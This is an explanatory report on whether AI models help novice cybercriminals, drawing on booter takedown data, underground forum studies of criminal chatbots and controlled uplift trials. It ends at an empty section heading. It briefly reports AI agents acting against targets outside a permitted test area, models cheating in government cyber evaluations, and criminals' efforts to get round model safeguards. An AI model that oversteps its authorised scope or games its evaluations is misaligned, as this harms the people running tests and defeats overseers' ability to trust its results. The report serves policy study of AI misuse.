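A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Offenders once needed their own network of machines or considerable technical knowledge to mount one. Websites known as booters or stressers now carry out these attacks for paying customers. A month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20 (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019, *Booting the Booters*).

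Booter customers appear to be young and unskilled. Police believe that most are minors, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online exams and to throw opponents out of video games. When police seized booter websites in 2022 and 2023, they redirected visitors to a page that Vu and colleagues ran, so the researchers could see how people arrived. Only about 2 percent of visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Some visitors may only have been curious, but the pattern fits customers who took few precautions. Many customers wrongly thought that using a booter was legal.

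Vu and colleagues report that many booter operators had used such services before running one. Operators could also be very young. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old who ran a service called Titaniumstresser and had carried out 594 attacks himself. His customers reportedly used the service for 1.7 million attacks.

Booters carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. Most last five to ten minutes and are too weak to bring down a major website, though they can cut off a home or an unprotected server. Most booters earn very little, but two men allegedly made more than $600,000 in two years from one called vDOS. Young people around this trade occasionally caused far more serious trouble. Three men aged 21 and 22 created Mirai, a program for taking over large numbers of internet-connected devices. Its code appeared on HackForums in September 2016, and three weeks later a Mirai attack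 caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix.

Booters are also the best-measured of these trades. Collier and colleagues used decoy servers, which booters unwittingly enlisted in their attacks, to model the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They allowed for seasonal variation and the upward trend, and looked for periods when the count fell well below the prediction. Vu and colleagues applied a similar method to later takedowns, using four sets of attack data.

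| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
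| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | n/a |

Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches may be coincidences. They concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, partly because the falls after sentencing varied so much between countries. A causal link is more plausible for the Webstresser takedown, because attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146 percent in the Netherlands, apparently in revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) separately measured the effect of the December 2018 takedown, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, but a smaller one than Collier and colleagues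 did, possibly because it did not adjust for the seasons.

The longest fall in booter attacks began when HackForums removed its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned the forum's owner. Customers lost the place where they had compared services and found working ones. Such small obstacles seem to put off many casual customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite.

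Search adverts were the cheapest measure and may have been the best at keeping new people out. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid a few thousand pounds for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. On an index where each country's weekly attacks in June 2016 equal 100, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

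Collier and colleagues infer that the earlier growth in Britain came from new users, not from existing users launching more attacks. The inference is reasonable because someone who already subscribes to a booter has less need to search for one. Of all the evidence from these four trades, this comes closest to separating growth in the number of offenders from growth in the crime each one commits. But it is indirect, since nobody observed individual users, and similar adverts in other European countries later had mixed results. British attacks began to grow again a few months after the campaign ended.

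Later takedowns were larger but did not have longer effects. Police seized 48 booters in December 2022, but 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, typically within two days. The revived sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, yet the total number of attacks recovered, so customers had probably found other services or methods. The initial fall in attacks may also have been partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

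Vu and colleagues found that some operators left the market, and that HackForums users no longer treated booting as legal. In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), their own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers set a modest standard for success, which is that booters become "niche services for more committed criminals" instead of casual tools for teenagers.

Few customers have faced prosecution. After the user database of the booter LizardStresser leaked in 2015, British police arrested six buyers and visited about 50 other registered users at home. Collier and colleagues knew of only one resulting court case, against a 17-year-old. In April 2026, police in 21 countries seized 53 domains and began sending warnings to more than 75,000 identified users, but arrested only four people (The Hacker News, 2026). *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the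 US Justice Department has charged 12 people over eight years, all for helping to provide such services. The department had already seized a NightmareStresser domain in 2022, and one security company said the booter had more than 550,000 users.

The leniency is partly deliberate, because police consider prevention more appropriate than prosecution for minors. Europol has begun what it calls a "prevention phase", which again includes search adverts aimed at young people, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

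### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The newcomers' offences were mostly small, such as a fake $20 note or a ten-minute attack on a home connection, partly because their tools were limited. A cheap booter subscription buys a weak attack, and an opportunist's printer produces notes that rarely survive a second transaction. People who start offending with the help of a general-purpose model may commit larger offences, because a model has no comparable limit. It can help with whatever fraud the user has in mind, including one aimed at a victim's life savings.

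The finding that small obstacles deter casual offenders is more likely to apply to AI models. Many booter customers gave up when paying became awkward, and British demand stopped growing when searches for booters brought up warning adverts. A model's refusal also reaches people while they are looking for help, so it might discourage the merely curious. But a refusal may only prompt them to look elsewhere, whereas the adverts warned that they could be prosecuted.

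Inkjet printers are the closest precedent for general-purpose models, because they were also ordinary products with millions of honest users. Governments left the printers on sale, changed the banknotes and worked with manufacturers to stop the machines from copying them. They could do this because a central authority issued every note and a copier had only a few fixed designs to recognise. A fraudulent email has no fixed design, and its wording may be identical to an honest one's. No single authority can redesign everything that a model's user might attack or imitate, from company payment procedures to payslips.

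Police could also seize the purpose-built crime tools, and a booter that returned after a seizure lost most of its visitors. They could hardly seize a general-purpose model that more than a billion people use, so they depend on its developer to close individual accounts. Closing an account cuts the user off from help with many offences at once. But an open-weight model has no accounts to close, and nobody can recall its files once people have copied them.

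Beginners who use general-purpose models also avoid a risk that came with free phishing kits, whose creators profited by stealing from the beginners who used them. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such motive, so a novice who succeeds with the model's help is more likely to keep the proceeds and has more reason to try again.

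## Which AI tools did cybercriminals choose from 2022 to 2025, and did novices benefit?

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, cybercriminals could choose between general-purpose models and criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as free of safeguards. The best evidence of what they chose comes from their conversations on underground forums. Up to the end of 2025, forum members talked a lot about criminal chatbots but showed little sign of using them. Interest moved to mainstream products, and most of the people who benefited could already program.

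### Three years of forum threads

Hughes and colleagues published the largest study of these conversations in March 2026. It draws on CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. The researchers searched for product names such as Claude and Gemini and terms such as "artificial intelligence", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. Many of the 97,895 threads probably had little to do with AI, since "model" has other meanings, so the figure is a poor measure of how much criminals talked about AI.

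The researchers tracked the discussion over time with a topic model, a program that groups similar texts. It found 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. The model sorted the texts only roughly, and on six boards devoted to AI it could not assign 43.7 percent of the threads to any topic. Two of the researchers also read 3,203 threads and coded them by theme. They drew 300 at random, took another 300 from across the topics, and had a language model pick the other 2,603 for their relevance to AI-assisted programming. One of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.

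The language model's selection alone suggested that forum users were mainly interested in programming with AI, but the other samples contained other, far more common uses. The language model also labelled 106 threads as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, which would have been the most direct evidence about novices. When the researchers read the threads, they found that the model's specific labels were nearly always wrong, so they did not analyse the counts. The paper by Hughes and colleagues passed peer review for the 25th Workshop on the Economics of Information Security.

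The researchers compared what they read with two futures they had imagined. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, one-person automated gangs would grow quickly and fight over customers and infected computers, and people skilled at directing AI would gain prestige. The milder future, "vibercrime", is named after "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary words and pays little attention to the code. In that future, one programmer could look after more projects, but the business of crime would stay much the same.

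By December 2025 the researchers had found only traces of both futures. Forum users hardly discussed agents, and the researchers found nobody selling AI services that would set up servers, run booters or handle cash-out.

### Why criminal chatbots failed

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Forum users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which a bot discussed crime, mostly in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether the tools were useful, and no significant evidence that novices had learned from them or built anything that worked. Discussion of these products declined from early 2024, as users turned to finding ways around mainstream models' restrictions.

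When one widely reported chatbot left the market, people who said they were its developers called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available model, so anyone could get similar results without them. They were complaining about bad publicity and had a reason to make the product sound harmless, but other researchers' tests are consistent with their account.

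*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious AI applications in 2023. Only 14 were services sold to criminals. The other 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people share chatbots. Sellers had mostly repackaged existing models. The researchers traced the applications to eight of these, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

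Customers did not always get the service they paid for. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but never received access. They tested nine other services. The best two wrote malicious code that compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program it can run, about two-thirds of the time. The worst did so 5 percent of the time, and price did not predict quality. Antivirus scanners missed most of the code that compiled, so some of the services had some use. But when the researchers asked for attacks on two known software flaws, none of the 22 programs that compiled succeeded. Seven programs worked only against training software that is vulnerable by design.

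The chatbots' phishing was also less convincing than ordinary phishing. Lin and colleagues showed emails and websites to 83 people, who recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The researchers left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot a fraud. All these results also come from models far weaker than today's.

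Sellers depended on companies that could withdraw the underlying model at any time. By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they used, and two when their websites shut down.

WormGPT still made money for its seller. Lin and colleagues traced 84 transactions totaling $28,325 over less than two months of 2023. The small number of transactions suggests far fewer customers than LabHost had. Buyers who received nothing were cheated, much as users of free phishing kits had been.

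Usage on FlowGPT suggests more demand. Malicious projects there averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. But Lin and colleagues searched for suspicious projects with a filter for sexual and otherwise inappropriate content, then counted any that gave at least one usable malicious answer. Many users may therefore have come for uncensored conversation and never asked about crime.

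Later forum studies found that cybercriminals preferred mainstream products. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025. ChatGPT came up in 32 threads, and WormGPT, the most discussed criminal product, in 13. The threads named 27 criminal AI products, but 21 appeared only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams, and some worried that a seller could secretly collect whatever the customer stole. Many of the products resold access to a mainstream model through a new interface, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*.

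In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They counted 968 mentions of general-purpose models and 109 of criminal chatbots in nine fraud communities between 2018 and January 2026. Some people name a product to warn others against it, so mentions don't measure use. Only 0.3 percent of posts and comments mentioned AI of any kind. Most of these were in the hacking community, and the communities for attacking banks and laundering money together accounted for eight mentions.

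### Who benefited from general-purpose models

Forum users who could already program found that general-purpose models saved them time. One user spent an hour trying ten email-sorting scripts before ChatGPT supplied one that worked immediately. Most of these stories were about legal jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found that in criminal projects, too, the models mainly replaced searching for error messages and copying code from websites. The researchers found no credible account of a model discovering a new vulnerability, and no malware on sale in which AI played a serious part.

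Ready-made scripts served novices better than new code from an AI model, probably because someone else had usually tested the scripts, while novices had to find and fix the model's mistakes themselves. Several forum users said that beginners got stuck fixing these mistakes because they could not tell which part had failed or what to ask for next. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with AI, another implied that a security analyst would find it easy to defeat.

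Some of these judgements come from people with an interest in the answer. Skill brings status on hacking forums, and members who spent years acquiring it may be reluctant to accept that a beginner can catch up in a week. One sceptic in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read said that AI had made scripts and phishing emails a little easier to write but that good malware still required expertise. The same person then admitted to probably defending their own job. A member of a French forum instead feared what a beginner could do with such powerful tools, but neither of the two described an actual novice.

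People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an early 2025 trial in which software developers expected AI to make them faster, but it made them 19 percent slower. Reports of saved time may therefore be exaggerated, although the tools have improved since.

Adoption was strongest in spam, social media bots and romance scams. These trades already relied on repeating a cheap task thousands of times, and a clumsy blog post does its author much less harm than a program that fails halfway through an attack. People who earned advertising money from low-quality websites used models to fill them with articles. Many published more to make up for income they were losing because internet users had begun to ask chatbots instead of visiting websites. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* also reports that some bot operators used AI to harass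 women, and that AI was good at hiding the patterns defenders look for.

Some romance scammers used AI models to try to hold more conversations at once, while others used them to put more effort into fewer victims, with cloned voices and faked video. Both approaches still took a lot of human work. Some scammers complained that potential victims had become more suspicious of automated messages or had turned to chatbots for romance. These schemes require little programming, so they should suit novices, but people who tried them did not necessarily earn a living. One forum user guessed that if 5,000 members copied a scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

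Safeguards made misuse harder but did not prevent it. From late 2024, users complained that methods for getting past safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some moved to open-weight models, which were slower, less capable and needed expensive hardware. DeepSeek, whose models users considered less restricted, was the second most discussed mainstream product in the threads Dupont and colleagues analysed.

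The models' safeguards probably hindered novices most. A skilled programmer can ask for help with one harmless-looking piece of a program without being refused, but a beginner who does not know how to divide up the work is more likely to ask for the whole malicious program. The safeguards may therefore partly explain why novices gained so little. If so, the forum evidence does not show how much a model without safeguards could help them.

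### Company and status

Criminologists have long argued that people learn to offend from other people. In social learning theory, as Dupont and colleagues summarise it, people are more likely to commit crimes if they have mixed with offenders who approve of crime, and if they expect more reward than punishment. The forums let newcomers mix with such offenders, and one user complained about AI-written replies, saying they had come "for human interaction". A chatbot can explain a technique, but it can't introduce a beginner to a supplier or build their reputation among other offenders.

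The excitement about criminal chatbots was largely social. Hughes and colleagues compare it to other ways beginners act the part of a hacker, such as buying gadgets or installing an operating system that professionals use. A person could enjoy showing friends a bot that talked about malware without intending to use any. This helps explain why people discussed these products so much but rarely reported success with them.

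Using AI did not bring members much status either. Some posted long chatbot-written explanations to build their reputations, which irritated the others. Members disagreed about whether programming with AI was lazy or a skill in itself. Hackers already admired social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away, and some members described using prompts to get around a model's restrictions as a form of it.

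Forum data can exaggerate how much company matters, because people who don't want company have less reason to join. Even on forums, many visitors stay only briefly. Sundriyal and colleagues divided fraud into six stages and found that 91 percent of accounts on Dread took part in no more than two. The typical account in this group posted twice, with less than a day between its first and last posts. Some of these people may have read for months or returned under another name. Others may have wanted only an answer, which a chatbot can also provide.

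### People the forums do not show

CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about organised gangs or states. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their sources included forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They too concluded that criminals were still curious about AI and experimenting with it in the first half of 2025. But members of closed forums also keep valuable knowledge to themselves, and some apparent criminals are undercover security analysts.

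A larger problem for counting new offenders is that some people may never join a forum because a general-purpose model already answers their questions. Forum users reported falling traffic, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and an ageing membership. If some would-be misusers now learn from a chatbot instead, the forums would look quieter and more sceptical even if the number of offenders were growing.

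Successful users may also stay silent to protect their income. Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals with a reliable method would have advertised it, because they could have earned money and prestige by selling it. Earlier advances did produce a trade in tools, guides and customer support, but when the researchers looked for a similar trade around AI, they found only trivial products.

The reply is convincing for anything a seller can package. It is weaker for a novice who commits fraud with an ordinary chatbot, because everyone else can open the same account and the novice has nothing to sell. Silence is also hard to interpret in the study's own data. Talk about automated article-writing peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suspect this was because the methods worked and people had less to ask. Talk about criminal chatbots also declined, but they treat that as a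 sign of failure. They have some reason to distinguish the two, since users had reported successes with articles, but a falling number of threads fits either explanation.

Since the study's data ended, criminals have also used more capable agents in intrusions. The AI-assisted phishing kit EvilTokens went on sale two months after the last thread in the data. Hughes and colleagues had expected to see products like this if AI brought real gains, so its release supports their reply about silence but makes their conclusion about AI's limited effect less certain for 2026.

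New criminal chatbots have appeared. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found Luciferus, a subscription service that could generate malware. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes another. In June 2026, an executive at the security company Halcyon spoke of a surge in AI crime tools (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Adverts show that sellers expect to find buyers, as WormGPT's seller did, and security companies profit from alarm. But the open-weight models available to these sellers are much better than those of 2023, so a new chatbot could be more useful than WormGPT even if its maker added just as little to the underlying model.

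Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that by June 2026, forum users were worried that AI would take work away from criminals. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed anxiety about legal programming jobs growing from mid-2025, and they suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime could come through unemployment. Programmers who turned to fraud after losing their jobs would already have the skills that the novices on these forums lacked.

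## How much do AI models improve what novices can do in controlled tests?

Controlled trials give people with and without a model the same task, so they can show what novices would have managed without one, which forum posts can't. In a trial by the research institute RAND using simulated cyberattacks, novices who used 2025 chatbots did somewhat better than those who didn't, but the difference could have been due to chance. A few months later, AI agents completed the same attacks with hardly any human help.

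### How an uplift trial works

In a controlled test, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use a general-purpose model, while the control group has only ordinary resources, usually the internet without AI. Both groups attempt the same task, which stands in for the offence. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't, but random assignment tends to even out such differences, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the model.

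*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers registered in advance which result would count as success, so they could not pick the most striking one afterwards. The people who judged the work did not know who had used a model. The researchers also blocked AI services on the control group's laptops, but 4 of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI to study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

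Researchers also have to decide who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models help people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Its chemistry novices had to have taken at least one college-level course in the subject without finishing a degree in it. Many would-be misusers know less than that, and some know more.

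A model can give excellent instructions without producing uplift if the control group does nearly as well with a search engine. Expert reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a meaningful uplift in only one of the four fields, radiological weapons.

Small trials often give unclear answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 24 of 50 novices complete a task with a model and 15 of 50 complete it without one, a gap of 18 percentage points. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in 15. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, so this one would not qualify. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 37 points. With 200 people in each group, the same gap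 would be significant, and the plausible range would narrow to between 9 and 27 points. A non-significant result from a small trial does not show that the model made no difference.

### What novices did with the chatbots of 2025

RAND ran its trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges resembled capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable computers to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a complete attack with successive steps.

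On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed.

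The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers divided the 157 participants by skill as well as by access to AI, which left fewer than 80 novices in each group. On the harder chains, a model could have raised a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the trial might still have recorded no successes in either group. The speed figures also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped weaker novices finish, they probably took longer than the others, so the comparison may understate how much time AI saved.

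AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If would-be misusers respond the same way, such models would increase attempted intrusions more than successful ones.

Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and a fifth of the AI group had to follow up three or more times. The same models might have helped more without safeguards.

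A smaller study of models from mid-2025 also found that novices made more progress with AI. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, recorded 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight tasks. Those with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71 steps. The difference was statistically significant in this analysis, but not in a second one that compared the groups task by task. Counting steps can reveal progress that a count of completed attacks would miss. On this evidence, the chatbots of 2025 helped novices get further into an attack but seldom helped them complete it.

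### Why the task matters

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had a similar outcome. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from about a quarter as many completions to 2.6 times as many. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

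Novices gained far more when they could do all the work at a computer. In a separate study of computer-based biology problems, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

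A chatbot produces text, so it helps most when the task requires text. In the laboratory, novices still had to handle equipment and notice when something had gone wrong. Many frauds combine writing with other work, such as cashing out.

RAND's participants also did hands-on work, although at a keyboard. A chatbot could suggest a command, but the novice had to run it, understand the result and decide what to ask next, all of which an agent can do itself.

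### The same attacks, carried out by agents

RAND repeated the challenges using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge into their prompts and intervened only when processes froze. In the earlier trial, people with technical backgrounds had failed some of the same challenges despite having a chatbot and eight hours.

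In this test, the researchers ran the agents themselves, without novices or a control group, so the result shows what an agent can do but not how often a beginner would get the same result. A beginner would first have to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues accept may deter some people, although a chatbot can help with that too. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution, whereas a criminal has to choose a target and, when an attack fails, may not know whether to keep trying or move on.

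The targets were passive, meaning nobody was watching for intruders or trying to shut them out. In one case, a model saved time by building on progress another model had left on the target, so the runs were not all independent. Such problems are common, and AISI found models cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

These flaws make the agents' results less certain, but they can hardly explain why people failed almost every hard challenge while agents solved them all. Agents have also done well outside contests. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent outperformed nine of the ten professionals.

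Long attacks remained difficult for agents until early 2026. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The average number of steps they completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. That spring, according to AISI, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations.

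### What uplift means when the model does the work

When an agent does the whole task, uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus the person's success rate working alone. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, whoever starts it. A novice who would have succeeded 2 percent of the time gains 78 percentage points, while an expert who would have succeeded 75 percent of the time gains 5. The task then requires only enough skill to install the agent and tell it what to do.

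People can also make an agent or a chatbot less effective. In the study of computer-based biology problems, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not use the models' full abilities. More recent evidence from cybersecurity shows that skilled people can still improve the results models get.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people to test a simulated network for weaknesses (penetration testing). They matched the participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI agent, Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Participants had eight hours and earned 1 to 8 points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on how serious it was. The researchers also had the agent attempt the task once without a person.

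| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | n/a |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | n/a |
| Found weaknesses inside the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Acted against targets outside the permitted area | 2 people | 15 people | Yes, 73 times |

The agent alone scored more points than the average person using it, but it earned all of them on the outer machines exposed to the internet. Most people who worked with the agent got further in. They intervened 1,131 times in total, nearly half the time to tell the agent what to do. The largest share of interventions came after an initial break-in, when an attacker has to decide where to go next.

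A single run is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone, since a second run might have gone better. The trial also doesn't show whether a novice could have given the same directions, because its participants were matched on penetration testing experience. Some of the interventions may have required expertise, and others only the persistence to tell the agent to try again.

AI helped the typical tester more than the best one. The median score was more than four times as high with AI, but the highest score came from someone working without it. That score also raised the control group's average, which would otherwise have been about 20.

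### Do novices or experts gain more?

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 novices with 24 experts. Each participant tried to work out what two unfamiliar programs did, with AI help on one, chosen at random, and without it on the other. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98 percent and matched that of the experts, who gained almost nothing. False answers from the model sometimes set experts back, particularly when they were looking for security flaws. The researchers used "novice" loosely, however, and looked for people who had already used AI for this kind of work, including students who had taken courses on analysing malicious software.

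Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be luck, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on another.

In a three-day contest run by the security training company Hack The Box in November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. The figures in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* show that AI's apparent effect on novices depends on what is measured. Trade press headlines such as IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) suggested that it hindered them.

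| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams | AI teams' gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10 percent | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5 percent | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI teams had the largest advantage in challenges solved when the comparison included lower-ranked teams, but their speed advantage was largest among the best teams. IT Brief reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. AI may still have helped these teams by letting them solve, however slowly, challenges they would otherwise have failed.

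Because this was a contest rather than a controlled trial, the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. The top 5 percent of the 120 AI teams is only six teams. Rank also depends on how well a team did with its agent, so a low-ranked AI team may have been experienced people with a badly configured agent. The average speed is uncertain too, because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower overall.

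The 3.2 figure can also mislead because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them. A rise in the solve rate from 1 to 5 percent on one very hard challenge would count as a fivefold advantage. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of teams that completed at least one challenge, which was about 73 percent for AI teams and 46 percent for human-only teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

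Overall, the tests suggest that models level what people are able to complete and multiply the speed of those who were already good.

The best evidence about large numbers of beginners comes from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. In most years from 2021 to 2024, 20 to 26 percent of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did, according to *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Among American middle and high school teams, the share that solved a hard challenge rose from about one in five to half in one year.

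Kearns and colleagues could not see who used AI, and some first-time participants may have practised elsewhere. But better teaching is unlikely to have caused such an abrupt change. The typical time to the first solution of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Some participants also left traces of agents, such as wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them. The jump came in the same spring that RAND's agents, in the retest, solved the challenges that had defeated its human participants, so beginners could probably already do something similar themselves.

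### From test results to real offences

The control groups in these trials had the internet or standard security software, so the trials do not show whether a model would do better than a phishing kit or a hired specialist. Unlike real offenders, the volunteers risked nothing by trying and could not keep any proceeds. A real offender might give up sooner for fear of arrest, or keep trying for weeks, whereas RAND's participants had eight hours.

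Most of this research concerns hacking, although the forum evidence suggests that AI caught on fastest in spam and romance scams. AISI has a method for measuring how models could assist with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but the method tests the models, not people using them. Researchers can't ethically run a whole fraud, so they can test only separate steps, such as writing a convincing message, and must estimate how many beginners could complete the rest.

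Tests of attackers alone leave out the help that AI gives defenders. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as suspicious. Security analysts who used it identified up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate. Microsoft sells the agent and ran the trial, so independent confirmation would be valuable. If the gains are real, a novice with an AI agent could pass every laboratory test and still do no better than before against a well-defended company. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but such tests would cost more, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

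Human trials also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. RAND's human trial was published nearly nine months after it began. At the rate AISI estimated, models could by then handle tasks almost four times as long. Testing AI agents without human participants is much faster, which may be why AISI's blog up to late October 2026 lists many such evaluations but no newer trial of people attempting cyberattacks.

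In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap has held, by the autumn of 2026 anyone with suitable hardware could run a model as capable as the ones in RAND's retest, with no developer monitoring how they used it.

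## Are new people breaking into organisations, or are experienced ones doing more?

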